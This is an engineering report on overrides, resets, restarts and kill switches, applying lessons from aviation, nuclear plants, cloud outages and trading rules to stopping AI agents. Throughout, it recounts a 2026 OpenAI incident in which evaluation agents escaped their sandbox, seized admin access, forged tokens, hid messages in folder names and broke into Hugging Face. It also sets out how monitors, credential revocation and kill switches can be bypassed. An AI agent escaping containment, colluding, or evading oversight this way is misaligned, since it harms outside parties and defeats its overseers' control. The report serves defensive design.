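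The old switches might not have saved the flight. They would have let the pilots disconnect MCAS and keep their electric trim, but Boeing's procedure for a runaway stabiliser was to use both switches, which on the older aircraft would have disconnected the electric trim as well. An override that disconnects only one system helps only if people are instructed and trained to use it that way. The crew could also have corrected the nose with electric trim before using the cutout switches, an option that US regulators had mentioned after the Lion Air crash, but they would have had to take these steps in the right order during an emergency with several misleading warnings.

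Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each high reading and move the stabiliser less, which reduces the need for an override. Reviewers should still ask what the operator will have to do after using each override, and whether the control needed to do it will still work.

### Containment venting at Fukushima Daiichi

After unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi lost its cooling in March 2011, steam and hydrogen raised the pressure in the containment well above its design limit. Operators needed to open an isolation boundary and release some of the gas, even though it was radioactive, because the pressure could rupture the containment. They had no quick way to do this. High pressure is a reason both to isolate a containment and to vent it, so an isolation signal is likely to be present when operators need the vent.

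The plant had a vent line, but its valves needed electricity and compressed air, and both had failed. The plant manager ordered preparations for venting shortly after midnight on March 12. Workers opened one valve by hand that morning. A second team turned back because of high radiation before reaching another valve. Staff then found a portable compressor, and the pressure fell at about 14:30. Hydrogen that had leaked into the reactor building exploded about an hour later.

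Venting was delayed by more than 14 hours, partly because equipment was missing and partly because TEPCO waited for residents to evacuate. The vent line also contained a metal disc that would burst only above a set pressure. The disc prevented an accidental release, but it also prevented operators from venting early, even with every valve open.

In June 2013, the NRC issued order EA-13-109 to owners of American boiling-water reactors with similar containments, known as Mark I and Mark II. The order requires vents that work during a severe accident, using installed equipment for at least 24 hours after the loss of normal power and compressed air. Operators must be able to control the vent from the control room or another accessible place, and to work it by hand from a safe place. The order also requires protection against accidental opening and an indicator showing the vent's status.

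These requirements show that a control can be hard to use by mistake without being hard to use in an emergency. Keeping a key in the control room adds seconds of delay, whereas placing a valve in a radioactive corridor added hours. Anyone considering a ban on overriding a protective action should first look for an accident in which that action itself becomes the hazard.

### Who should have the last word

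Engineers disagree about whether a person should always be able to overrule automatic protection. In normal operation, for example, the flight computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank angle, structural load and the angle of the wing to the airflow. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near some of these limits, but the pilot can still exceed them.

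The argument for letting pilots override flight computers is that designers cannot foresee every emergency and computers may act on false data. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, faulty data from one unit on an Airbus A330 caused the flight computers to pitch the nose down suddenly. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. More than 100 people were injured.

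Three Mile Island supports the opposite view. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically and correctly, but within minutes the operators reduced the flow because a misleading water-level reading made them think the coolant system was too full. Much of the core then melted, which probably would not have happened if they had left the pumps alone. Afterwards, the NRC told plants of the same type to keep the pumps running until they met stated conditions, including a coolant temperature at least 50 °F (28 °C) below boiling.

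That instruction is a useful compromise because a person still makes the decision but must base it on measurements they have checked. It works when the person has a few minutes and a second reading for comparison. Neither the Qantas captain nor the Ethiopian crew had much time, so their safety depended on the automation having good data and limited authority from the start.

Shutting a system down should be subject to different rules from keeping it running. Anyone on duty should be able to start a shutdown whatever the automation indicates, since a needless one usually wastes only time and money. Keeping a system running against a protective signal can expose other people to the hazard, so it should require evidence, a narrow scope and a time limit. The exception is a system that is dangerous to stop, such as emergency cooling or an aircraft in flight. Its designer has to allow for both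 wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing, and a rule that always gives people or always gives computers the final say will fail to prevent one of these errors.

### The monitors that did not run at OpenAI

In software, a bypass is often a gap in coverage. A team can bypass monitoring without disabling it by starting a new kind of job that the monitoring never included. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but this monitoring did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations.

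They also ran without the protections the company uses for customers. Besides the classifiers and auto-review, these include system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the production harness (the program that runs the agent's loop). Measuring the models' hacking ability justified bypassing the classifiers, but not leaving out a monitor that only reads the agent's work and pages staff, because such a monitor does not change the result. At Millstone, too, there was a good reason to block one protection, but others were lost with it.

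The missing protections may have made a large difference. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt. This is the company's own result on a test designed after the incident, and it is weak evidence about agents that have already joined others on a message board. But a system prompt is easy to add, and evaluators could run the test both with and without it, using much stronger isolation when it is absent.

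The value of the monitors is more disputed. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, questions whether monitoring written reasoning can be precise enough at scale, because a warning sign that appears in millions of records is of little use. It also notes that the first useful signs came from infrastructure data. That is weak evidence against the monitors, since they were not running on these evaluations and could not have given the first sign. The concern about precision is stronger, because almost every record of a hacking test mentions exploits. A monitor would need to look for targets outside the test rather than for hacking in general.

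Switching off the classifiers was acceptable only because the agents were supposed to be in a sealed environment. Once an agent reached the internet, that condition no longer held. The rule for operating bypasses suggests that the platform should then have restored the classifiers or paused the run automatically, just as the low-pressure block at Millstone lifted when the pressure rose. Pausing is better for an evaluation, because switching the classifiers on halfway through would make the result meaningless.

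### A bypass record for an agent platform

A company that runs agents can combine these requirements in one record, which its platform checks before starting any job without a standard safeguard. The example below is for a hacking evaluation.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact safeguard, model, job and permitted targets | Cyber classifiers only, for one evaluation of one model, against the test machines listed |
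| Reason | Why the job cannot run with the safeguard active | The classifiers would block the hacking that the test measures |
| Owner | The person responsible, and a different person who approved it | The lead researcher; approved by the security engineer on duty |
| Expiry | A time, and any condition that ends the bypass sooner | Friday at 18:00, or at the first connection to an unlisted address |
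| Compensating measure | What protects against the same hazard in the meantime | A network monitor outside the test environment that pauses the run automatically |
| Visible status | Where staff will see the bypass, and which other safeguards it weakens | The security team's main display, and a label on every alert from the run |

The scope field would have helped the on-call staff who investigated the June 27 port sweep. A list of permitted targets would have let them check whether the test had any reason to scan those machines. The label on an alert should also show the limits of the bypass, or staff may treat the bypass as permission for anything the agent does.

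The platform has to enforce the expiry itself. When the time or condition arrives, it should pause the job unless the owner and a second person have approved an extension. Neither agents nor the program that runs them should be able to edit the records. If the service that stores the records fails, the platform should refuse new bypasses and let security staff cancel existing ones through a separate control. Cancelling all existing bypasses at once would be safer for outsiders, but could interrupt hundreds of legitimate jobs because of a database fault.

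The status field should include indirect effects, as the NRC staff wanted at River Bend. If engineers turn off a logging service for repairs, every monitor that reads those logs loses its input, even though it still appears as "on". The display should mark all affected jobs as degraded.

A record covers only the bypasses that someone declares, and nobody declared the gap at OpenAI. The platform should therefore compare the list of running jobs with the list of jobs sending data to each monitor. Suppose 2,000 jobs are running, the monitor is receiving data from 1,940, and 45 of the remaining 60 have a valid bypass record. The other 15 are running without protection or permission, and the platform should pause them until someone explains why the monitor is not receiving their data.

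## Reset and restart as separate decisions

In November 1979, the Virginia Electric and Power Company reported a fault at unit 1 of its North Anna nuclear plant. After the emergency cooling system started, pressing the reset buttons moved some ventilation dampers, the plates that open and close air ducts, from their emergency positions back to normal. A reset is supposed to leave equipment where it is, so that moving it remains a separate decision.

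### Letting the protective action finish

Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603-1991 requires a protective action to run to completion once a person or the automatic system has started it. After that, only deliberate operator action may return the safety system to normal. The exceptions closely resemble those in the NRC's draft guide on manual initiation.

Designers usually meet the requirement with a latch, which holds the signal until someone resets it. Without a latch, a purge valve could repeatedly start to close and then reverse as containment pressure hovered around the isolation setpoint. The standard does not require each sensor channel to latch, so the designer can place the latch after the voting logic. The channels then continue to show the current pressure while the valve stays shut, so operators can see whether the cause has passed.

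Stopping AI agents also takes several steps, such as blocking new launches, withdrawing credentials and ending programs. If someone orders the agents to resume partway through, the software should finish the stop before accepting the order. Otherwise, some agents may keep running with valid credentials after staff believe all of them have stopped.

### Equipment that moved on reset

The company's investigation found that the fault at North Anna affected much more than a few dampers, and the NRC's *Bulletin 80-06* (1980) lists seven groups of affected equipment. A reset would open the dampers that isolated the control room from outside air and move others so that air bypassed the filters in the area housing safety equipment. It could also reopen valves that supplied cooling water to the containment.

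The recirculation spray pumps, which help cool the containment, had the opposite problem. A timer started them about three minutes after the signal, and if an operator pressed reset before the timer ran out, they did not start at all. An operator who had watched the valves close in the first minute could easily have thought the protective action was over.

A reset can make equipment move if an old command is still in place. Suppose a damper's switch stays at "open" throughout an accident while an isolation signal blocks that command. When the reset clears the signal, the damper opens. A circuit that requires a new "open" command after the reset prevents this.

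Surry 1 and Beaver Valley had similar circuits, and the same engineering firm, Stone and Webster, had worked on all three plants. The NRC therefore told the owners of every operating reactor to check all their safety systems and report within 90 days. The owners had to use detailed electrical schematics, because the agency had found that simpler logic diagrams might not match what builders had installed. They also had to test that the equipment stayed in its emergency position when the emergency signal disappeared or an operator reset the signal.

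One utility identified 11 systems that might change position on a manual reset, according to NRC records. In another case, the NRC accepted an owner's reasons for leaving the dampers on containment fan coolers unmodified. A reviewer can allow such exceptions only after finding out which equipment would move and what would happen as a result.

A scheduler can hold an old command in the same way. If it is set to run 500 agents and the kill switch only blocks new launches, lifting the block will start all 500. In Kubernetes, resuming a suspended scheduled job can immediately start a run it missed. The kill switch should also set the required number of agents to zero, so that restarting them takes a new instruction.

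### Reopening one line at a time

Item II.E.4.2, the post-accident requirement that also called for diverse isolation signals, prohibits designs in which resetting the isolation signal reopens containment valves. Reopening them must require deliberate operator action. The NRC's review plan also requires operators to reopen them valve by valve or line by line, using controls that preserve electrical independence and meet the single-failure criterion.

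Opening the lines one at a time lets operators check for a leak after each step. It also limits the harm from a mistake, because turning the wrong switch opens one path through the wall instead of dozens.

The review plan does not let a plant owner leave the circuits unchanged and instead tell operators to turn every valve's switch to "closed" before pressing reset. That method would make the isolation boundary depend on the operators' memory. In the earlier example of 40 valves and one oversight in a thousand, about 4% of resets would reopen at least one valve.

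ISO 13850 sets a similar rule for machinery. An emergency stop stays in effect until someone releases the button that triggered it, usually by twisting or pulling it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to restart it. Going to the button gives that person a chance to see whether a colleague is still inside the machine. If two workers have each pressed a different button, IEC 60204-1 requires that both be released before the machine can restart.

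Software should keep stop orders separate for the same reason. If the security team stops an agent because of a stolen password and the database team stops it because of a faulty migration, fixing the migration should clear only the database team's order.

### Restarts that overloaded Google Cloud

Restarting can do harm even after engineers have removed the original fault. On June 12, 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted services around the world. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer whose checkout system had problems, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

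The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request has permission and is within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code that could not handle blank fields in a policy record. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The policy spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly.

The new code included a "red button" to switch off the faulty part. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, but the red button was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the outage began. The rollout finished within 40 minutes. Such a switch is therefore of limited use until staff can apply it everywhere quickly.

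Smaller regions then began to recover. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they depended on. Engineers had to limit how fast new copies started and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. If that figure counts from the start of the outage, the region took two hours to recover after the rollout finished.

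Google reported that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard way to spread out retries. Suppose 10,000 programs restart and each reads a database that can handle 500 requests a second. If they all start in the same second, they send 20 times that number. Many requests fail, and the programs retry at the same time. If each program first waits a random time of up to 60 seconds, the average falls to about 167 requests a second. With exponential backoff, a program whose request still fails doubles its waiting time before each new attempt.

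The same thing could happen if a company resumed thousands of paused agents at once. OpenAI's shared software server became unavailable under heavy agent activity on July 4, 2026.

Google Cloud engineers restarted more cautiously after a power failure at a data centre in the London region on October 20, 2026. Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed time to recover. The engineers held back services that would have made the recovery harder. After checking the stored data, they began gradually readmitting traffic at 11:45 and had core services back to normal by 12:29.

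Customers therefore waited almost three and a half hours after the power came back. Google acknowledges that its precautions against losing data lengthened the recovery for some of them. The delay was still reasonable, because lost data might have been impossible to replace.

### Resuming evaluations on July 7, 2026

Before Google's engineers restarted Service Control, they knew why it had crashed. OpenAI had a much less complete explanation when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, 2026.

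After the intrusion into the shared software server, staff rebuilt it and brought it back online early on July 6. They removed a credential that many jobs had shared, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and limited the requests agents could make. Later that day, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses.

These repairs were sensible, and the rejected requests made them appear to have worked. But at 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. By 16:01 they had also started a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names instead of leaving them in files as before. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

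The repairs closed the route agents had used to take over the server but did not address why they were attacking it. One reason was that many of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Some of the difference may arise because agents spent longer on difficult tasks, and those that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. Either way, resuming with the same tasks recreated the pressure to look for help outside the test. Rebuilding the server also did not remove what the model had learned from the old message board during training.

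Google could safely restart after disabling one piece of code. Closing the known route is much weaker evidence that restarting an agent is safe because, unlike a crashed program, an agent that cannot finish its task may keep looking for another route.

### OpenAI's conditions for re-enabling work

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI made much broader changes. It required every job in the affected research environment to run inside a small virtual machine, which separates the job from the computer underneath. It initially denied these jobs all outbound network access and eventually removed the shared software server from that environment.

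On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the break-in and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations needed clearance before resuming.

OpenAI now re-enables work one workload at a time, with conditions covering the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. This resembles reopening a containment one line at a time, because approval for one evaluation does not restart the others. In its August report, the company does not specify what evidence would satisfy each condition, and it lists who may approve a restoration among the rules still to be clarified.

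To keep separate approvals from becoming a formality, OpenAI could reasonably approve similar jobs as a group if they use the same model, tools and network permissions. A change to any of these should require a new approval.

### A restart checklist

The table below lists six conditions for restarting a system of AI agents and compares them with what OpenAI has reported about July 7.

| Condition | Evidence the approver should see | Position on July 7, 2026 |
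|---|---|---|
| Staff know the cause | An explanation of how the system failed and why it acted as it did | Staff had found the server flaw, but leaders had missed the significance of the message board |
| The boundary is intact | Tests from inside that try several ways out, including new ones | Staff had blocked the known flaw; agents found another way out within about a day |
| Staff have replaced the credentials | A list of every password, token and key the agents could have read, with replacement dates | Staff had revoked agents' credentials and removed the shared one from new jobs |
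| The monitors are on | A test alert from the job itself that reaches the staff on call | The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations |
| The approver is independent | The name of someone outside the team that wants to resume, with authority to refuse | OpenAI's report names no approver |
| The return is staged | The size and length of each stage, and the signal that will stop it | OpenAI's report describes no stages |

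The credentials on the list should include signing keys, which a server uses to create access tokens. On July 19, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in server storage that anyone could read, and used it to create a new administrator token. Revoking individual tokens would not have kept them out, because they could make more. Staff therefore have to replace the signing key and search shared storage for anything the agents left behind.

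Monitors may depend on the system that has stopped. During Google's outage in June 2025, some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Google's public status page was affected too, so the company took about an hour to post its first report. Operators should restart the monitors and confirm they work before restarting anything else.

An independent approver has less to gain from a quick restart than a research team waiting for results. But an outsider may not understand the system well enough to challenge the team's explanation. The approver should therefore be able to call on a technical reviewer and order further tests. The approver should also confirm that the company has met any legal conditions for resuming. Naming a deputy prevents delays when the approver is away.

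Some services cannot stay off until engineers fully understand the fault. For these, the approver can allow a limited restart, with the suspect function disabled and a deadline for completing the investigation. Google restored Service Control before redesigning it, but froze manual policy updates and all changes to the software until it could finish the repairs.

The right length for each stage depends on the hazard. An overloaded database usually shows up within minutes, whereas an agent may need many attempts to find a way out. If an agent would escape in one run out of 500, a first stage of 20 runs would reveal the problem only about 4% of the time, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an escape. Agents that share discoveries could also be more dangerous in a large group than a small trial suggests. A first stage without incident therefore justifies only a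 slightly larger one, with an automatic stop at the first forbidden connection.

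## Find every path to be cut when there are no valves

A containment designer works from a numbered list of penetrations (the pipes, ducts and cables that pass through the wall), but an AI agent can open new paths at any time. The restart checklist requires proof that the boundary is intact, which staff can test only if they know where the boundary is.

Powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so pulling one plug won't stop them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Operators can cut an agent off in several places, but no single cut reaches everything.

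| Where to cut | What the operator does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Ends the program that runs the agent's loop | Scripts on other machines, and the scheduler's instruction to keep an agent running |
| Scheduler | Removes the job and blocks new launches | Programs that the agent started without the scheduler, and jobs on other clusters |
| Inference service | Refuses the agent's calls, or takes the model out of service | Actions already under way, and other models the program could call |
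| Credentials | Disables the agent's identity and revokes every key it could have read | Services that need no login, and sessions that are already open |
| Outbound network | Blocks connections that leave the machine or the cluster | Damage inside the boundary, and indirect routes through permitted services |
| Stored weights | Moves the files to restricted storage and changes the encryption keys | Models already loaded into memory, and copies elsewhere |
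| Machine | Isolates it or shuts it down | Other machines, and anything the agent has already sent out |
| Power | Cuts the electricity to a rack or a building | Other sites; it also stops everyone else's work there |

Blocking access to the stored weights does not stop a running model, because each inference server has already loaded them into memory. Staff also have to unload the model or restart the servers.

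Revoking a credential does not always cut off access immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether the issuer has revoked it. If tokens last an hour, a revoked one may keep working for up to an hour, or half an hour on average if the revocation comes at a random time. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay.

In most emergencies, operators should block new launches first, because the scheduler could otherwise undo their later steps. They can then disable the agent's identity and block its outbound network, which also restrains any undiscovered programs on the same machines. Next, they can end the processes, after saving their memory if there is time. They should usually leave cutting off whole machines or the power until last, because it disrupts more people. But if the agent is destroying files on its own machine, operators should freeze that machine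 at once, because blocking the network will not help.

### Finding a complete cut

Mathematicians call this task finding a cut in a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. Here the nodes are programs, machines, services and stores of data, and a link runs from one node to another if the first can change something in the second. The starting points are all the programs that act for the agent, and the targets are everything the company wants to protect. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from any starting point to any target. Closing all the isolation valves on a containment makes such a cut.

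Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent changes customer records and issues refunds through a gateway, a server that passes on its requests. The agent has also placed a script on the build server, which engineers use to prepare new software, and every night that script changes customer records with the build server's own key.

| Link | From | To | Key needed |
|---|---|---|---|
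| a | Agent | Gateway | Key 1 |
| b | Gateway | Customer database | None |
| c | Gateway | Payment service | None |
| d | Agent | Build server | Key 1 |
| e | Build server | Customer database | Key 2 |

The three routes are a–b, a–c and d–e. An operator who ends the agent's program and revokes key 1 removes links a and d, which cuts every route out of the agent on the diagram. But the script is already on the build server, which has become a second starting point, and link e still connects it to the database. The script runs again that night. To complete the cut, the operator must also revoke key 2 or delete the script.

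A diagram of the agent's present connections leaves out anything the agent set up through earlier ones. If the agent could have left a program on a machine, staff should treat that machine as another starting point for tracing paths until they have checked it.

A forgotten copy of the agent has the same effect. Suppose the agent saved its task record and key 1 to a rented machine outside the company, where a second agent now runs. If the operator blocked only the first agent's machine, the second agent could still use the gateway. Revoking key 1 would end both agents' access to the gateway. An operator who suspects hidden copies should therefore cut something that every copy needs.

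The smallest number of links that must be cut to block every route equals the largest number of routes that share no link (Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory). In the example, routes a–b and d–e share no link, so closing any one link would not have been enough even before the agent placed the script. A designer can reduce the number of cuts needed by forcing traffic through a bottleneck. If the build server could reach the database only through the gateway, shutting the gateway would cut every route.

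The smallest cut may not be the cheapest. Suppose revoking key 2 delays software releases, which costs $2,000 an hour, while freezing the database and closing the payment service stops all sales, which costs $50,000 an hour. Revoking both keys is better if staff trust their diagram. If they suspect it omits some scripts, they could freeze the database and close the payment service for ten minutes while they search, at a cost of about $8,300.

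Cutting around the targets works even if nobody knows where the agent's programs are, but it protects only the targets on the list. An agent with internet access can harm people the company has never dealt with. To protect them, operators have to cut close to the agent.

The single-failure criterion applies here too, so staff should break each route in two different ways. On the build server, they should revoke key 2 and also delete the script, in case another copy of either exists.

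Given a complete diagram, a computer can find the minimum cut through thousands of links in seconds, but completing the diagram is difficult. If there are 50 routes and staff have a 98% chance of finding each one, they have only about a 36% chance of finding them all.

It is therefore better to limit which links can exist. If the network allows only connections on a short list, the designer again has something like numbered penetrations. Since July 2026, OpenAI has been restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations and adding controls that prevent jobs from changing their own network boundaries. High-risk code runs behind two separate layers of network isolation, similar to the valves inside and outside a containment wall. One layer surrounds the code's sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in) and the other surrounds the whole cluster.

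The approved list has to include indirect routes. The jobs in the July incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did. For each permitted connection, a reviewer should check what the machine at the other end can reach, then do the same for each of those machines until the route ends.

### Ten days of stops in July 2026

OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face shows how long a cut can take without a full list of paths. After the alert on July 19, staff stopped the agents in stages, and at each stage something was still running or reachable.

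| Date (UTC) | What staff stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, from 17:37 | Active runs of the ExploitGym evaluation | New runs, until staff fully blocked them on July 20 |
| July 20, first hours | Six pods (groups of programs that run together), 311 repositories and 22 administrator accounts | Agents' files in an account at another company |
| July 20 onwards | All launches of ExploitGym, and outbound network access for jobs in the affected research environment | The same family of models in other work |
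| By July 23 | All the work that staff knew of involving that family, and access to its weights | A checkpoint that staff had not found |
| July 25 | All training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| July 29 | That checkpoint | Nothing further that the company has reported |

Stopping the evaluation did not remove what the agents had made. According to OpenAI, one agent created an administrator account at 16:48 on July 19, and staff deleted it at 00:55 the next morning. The account remained for more than seven hours after staff began stopping the runs. Anyone with its password could have used it during that time.

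The agents had also created load balancers (servers that distribute incoming traffic) that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. A plan that closed only the connections on the original network diagram would have missed them. Staff added controls to prevent anyone from creating more, and deleted private network links between the research environment and a service for fetching web pages.

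Staff reinstalled the worker machines they knew agents had compromised, then began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding takes longer than deleting suspicious accounts one at a time, but it also removes changes that nobody has found. It is worth the delay when an agent has had administrator access, because staff are then unlikely to find every change.

Some of the paths ran through other companies. Agents had kept files in an account on an outside storage service, and staff preserved the public files before removing them. These included Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI could not revoke itself. According to OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised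 that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face acted on its own, but another company might not have noticed the intrusion. An inventory should therefore record who can close each outside path and how to reach them at night.

### What an inventory of models needs to contain

Staff had to cut off the evaluation, the model and the stored weights separately. Blocking ExploitGym did not stop other jobs from using the same model. Stopping those jobs would not have prevented someone from starting new ones, so staff also locked down the weights. They later moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies they could find from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. A new key protects only the files encrypted with it, so someone with an old copy and the old key could still decrypt that copy.

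OpenAI does not explain why training and inference were still running on July 25, two days after staff reported that all the family's workloads had been shut down. The later order may have added derived models, or turned a temporary shutdown into a lasting ban. The first report may also have been incomplete, and the discovery on July 29 proved that it was in at least one case.

The company describes that last checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may explain why staff missed it. If a checkpoint receives one request every three days on average, at random times, staff who watch the network for a full day have only about a 28% chance of seeing it used. They would need nine days for a 95% chance. A search for rarely used models therefore has to begin with the stored files and the servers that have loaded them, although traffic records are good for finding busy models.

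The number of model files grows quickly. If a training run saves 50 checkpoints and researchers make four derived models with 20 checkpoints each, there are 130 versions, or 390 copies if each is kept in three places. A register should give every version a permanent identifier and record its parent, its storage locations and the jobs that have loaded it. Staff could then select one model and stop everything descended from it.

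The storage system should create these records automatically, because a researcher who copies a checkpoint for a quick test may not think to register it. Inference servers could also refuse to load any unregistered file. That would interrupt some legitimate research, but trying to load a forgotten copy would produce a visible error.

A reviewer should check whether OpenAI's planned shutdown tool can select a model along with every version derived from it, since the July shutdown took longest at that level.

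A complete stop doesn't have to include every model involved in an incident. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the break-in, and OpenAI reports no effect on the availability of its products, which include GPT-5.6. The version customers use has safeguards that the evaluation lacked, so OpenAI had a reason to block the unsafe configuration and leave the product running. The block has to cover every way of running the model without those safeguards, including evaluations with other names.

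### Trading rules on cancelling orders

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 also began with a forgotten copy. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The defective function stayed on that server. The unwanted trades collected in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

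Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order, and the trader, trading desk or client. The regulation supplements MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on financial markets.

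The European Commission explains that a firm needs this information to withdraw orders effectively. Without it, the firm could cancel all its orders but could not cancel only those from one faulty algorithm.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps national regulators apply these rules, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the firm may combine switches and procedures across different trading systems rather than use one physical button. However, a single decision must be able to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset. This is a sensible standard for AI agents too. A company with three cloud providers may need three sets of commands, but the person who orders the stop should have to decide only once.

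The same regulation requires a firm, before it puts an algorithm into use, to limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, its orders and positions, and the number of venues it sends orders to. The annual stress tests cover the kill function and include message volumes twice the highest of the previous six months. Without such a test, a firm might discover only during a malfunction that its cancel commands were queued behind the orders they were meant to cancel.

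The American rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), instead requires brokers with market access to check orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", although another registered broker may take over some of the regulatory checks by contract. The rule does not mention a kill switch or require the broker to trace orders to an algorithm.

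A gate of this kind is the bottleneck in the graph. It can reject a bad order whichever program sent it, so even an unlisted copy of an algorithm cannot bypass it if every route to the market goes through it. But it only blocks orders that break its limits. A faulty algorithm might send plausible orders through it for a long time, and staff would then need to trace and cancel them.

The gate also has to stand between the fault and the market. The American rule already applied to Knight in 2012, and the firm had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, the program that sent them to the market. But the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks on the orders leaving SMARS. SMARS was creating the unwanted orders, so the earlier checks could not detect them. A filter on the user's request to an AI agent has the same weakness, so the last check should examine the action the agent is about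 to take.

Neither rule undoes completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted sales.

Both methods would be useful for agents. A company could label every action with the agent, the model version and the person responsible, and have scripts and sub-agents inherit the label. These labels are trustworthy only if agents do not share credentials. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential, so a log of its use could not have shown which job was responsible.

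A gate is harder to build for agents than for traders. Software can compare an order's price and size with a limit, but a command to run a program may have no obvious limit to check. A gate works well for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, which have recognisable forms. For general computer access, the company has to rely more on isolation.

Trading supervisors are still working out how to apply their rules consistently. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators because their practices had diverged on subjects such as pre-trade controls and testing. The briefing also covers the growing use of AI in trading algorithms.

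### A commercial kill switch for agents

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch. One announcement lists four levels at which an operator can stop activity: a single request, a session, one agent or a whole tenant (everything that runs under one customer's account). The operator can let current work finish or cut off traffic immediately. Another announcement lists three levels: one session, one type of agent and the entire fleet. It gives the third quarter of 2026 for general release.

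MuleSoft also claims that the product revokes the agent's tokens and that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," but the product's instructions describe a narrower control.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a kill switch that blocks an agent's access to a model proxy, a server that passes requests to an AI model. In the graph, this removes the link between the agent and the model. The switch works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. Staff have to register each agent and apply the kill-switch policy separately to every proxy they want to protect.

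The proxy recognises a blocked agent by exactly matching the identifier in its token. An agent that obtained another agent's token would presumably get through, as would one that called a model without the proxy. A script that needs no model would also keep running unless the token revocation stopped it. A buyer should test each case before relying on the vendor's promise.

MuleSoft also promises that restoring an agent returns it to the exact state it was in before the freeze, with no manual data repairs. That may be true of the agent's own memory, but someone would still have to check any migration or payment that the stop interrupted.

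The product could still handle many ordinary failures well. If a registered agent gets caught in a loop and runs up a large bill, blocking its access to the model stops most of the spending within seconds, because the agent is not trying to get around the control. There is much weaker evidence that the product would stop an agent that has found other credentials and can use them.

### Chips that need a licence to run

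All these cuts depend on knowing something about the agent, such as its identifier, its keys or its location. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposes a control that depends on the hardware instead. A security module on each AI chip would check for an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. If it found no valid licence, the module would block the chip from operating.

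In principle, this would stop any model on a licensed chip, including a stolen copy that its developer could not find. The inventory would list chips rather than copies of software, because chips are made in factories and are easier to count than files that can be copied. The authorities would still need to track who owned the chips and inspect some of them for tampering.

CNAS mainly had export controls in mind. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a chip smuggled abroad. That kind of enforcement can take weeks, which is far too slow for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

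How quickly a chip stops depends on how long its licence lasts. If licences last 30 days and the decision to stop comes at a random time, a chip will run for another 15 days on average. A one-day licence reduces this to 12 hours, and a one-hour licence to 30 minutes. But with one-hour licences, a failure of the renewal service would shut down every chip within an hour, including those running hospital systems. A separate command to cancel a licence immediately would avoid this trade-off for chips that could still receive it.

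Much of the technology already exists. CNAS notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA sell chips with many of the necessary features, and that Apple uses similar mechanisms to block unauthorised apps on iPhones. But most commercial versions cannot withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. Software updates could deliver an early version sooner, and later chips could show visible signs of tampering.

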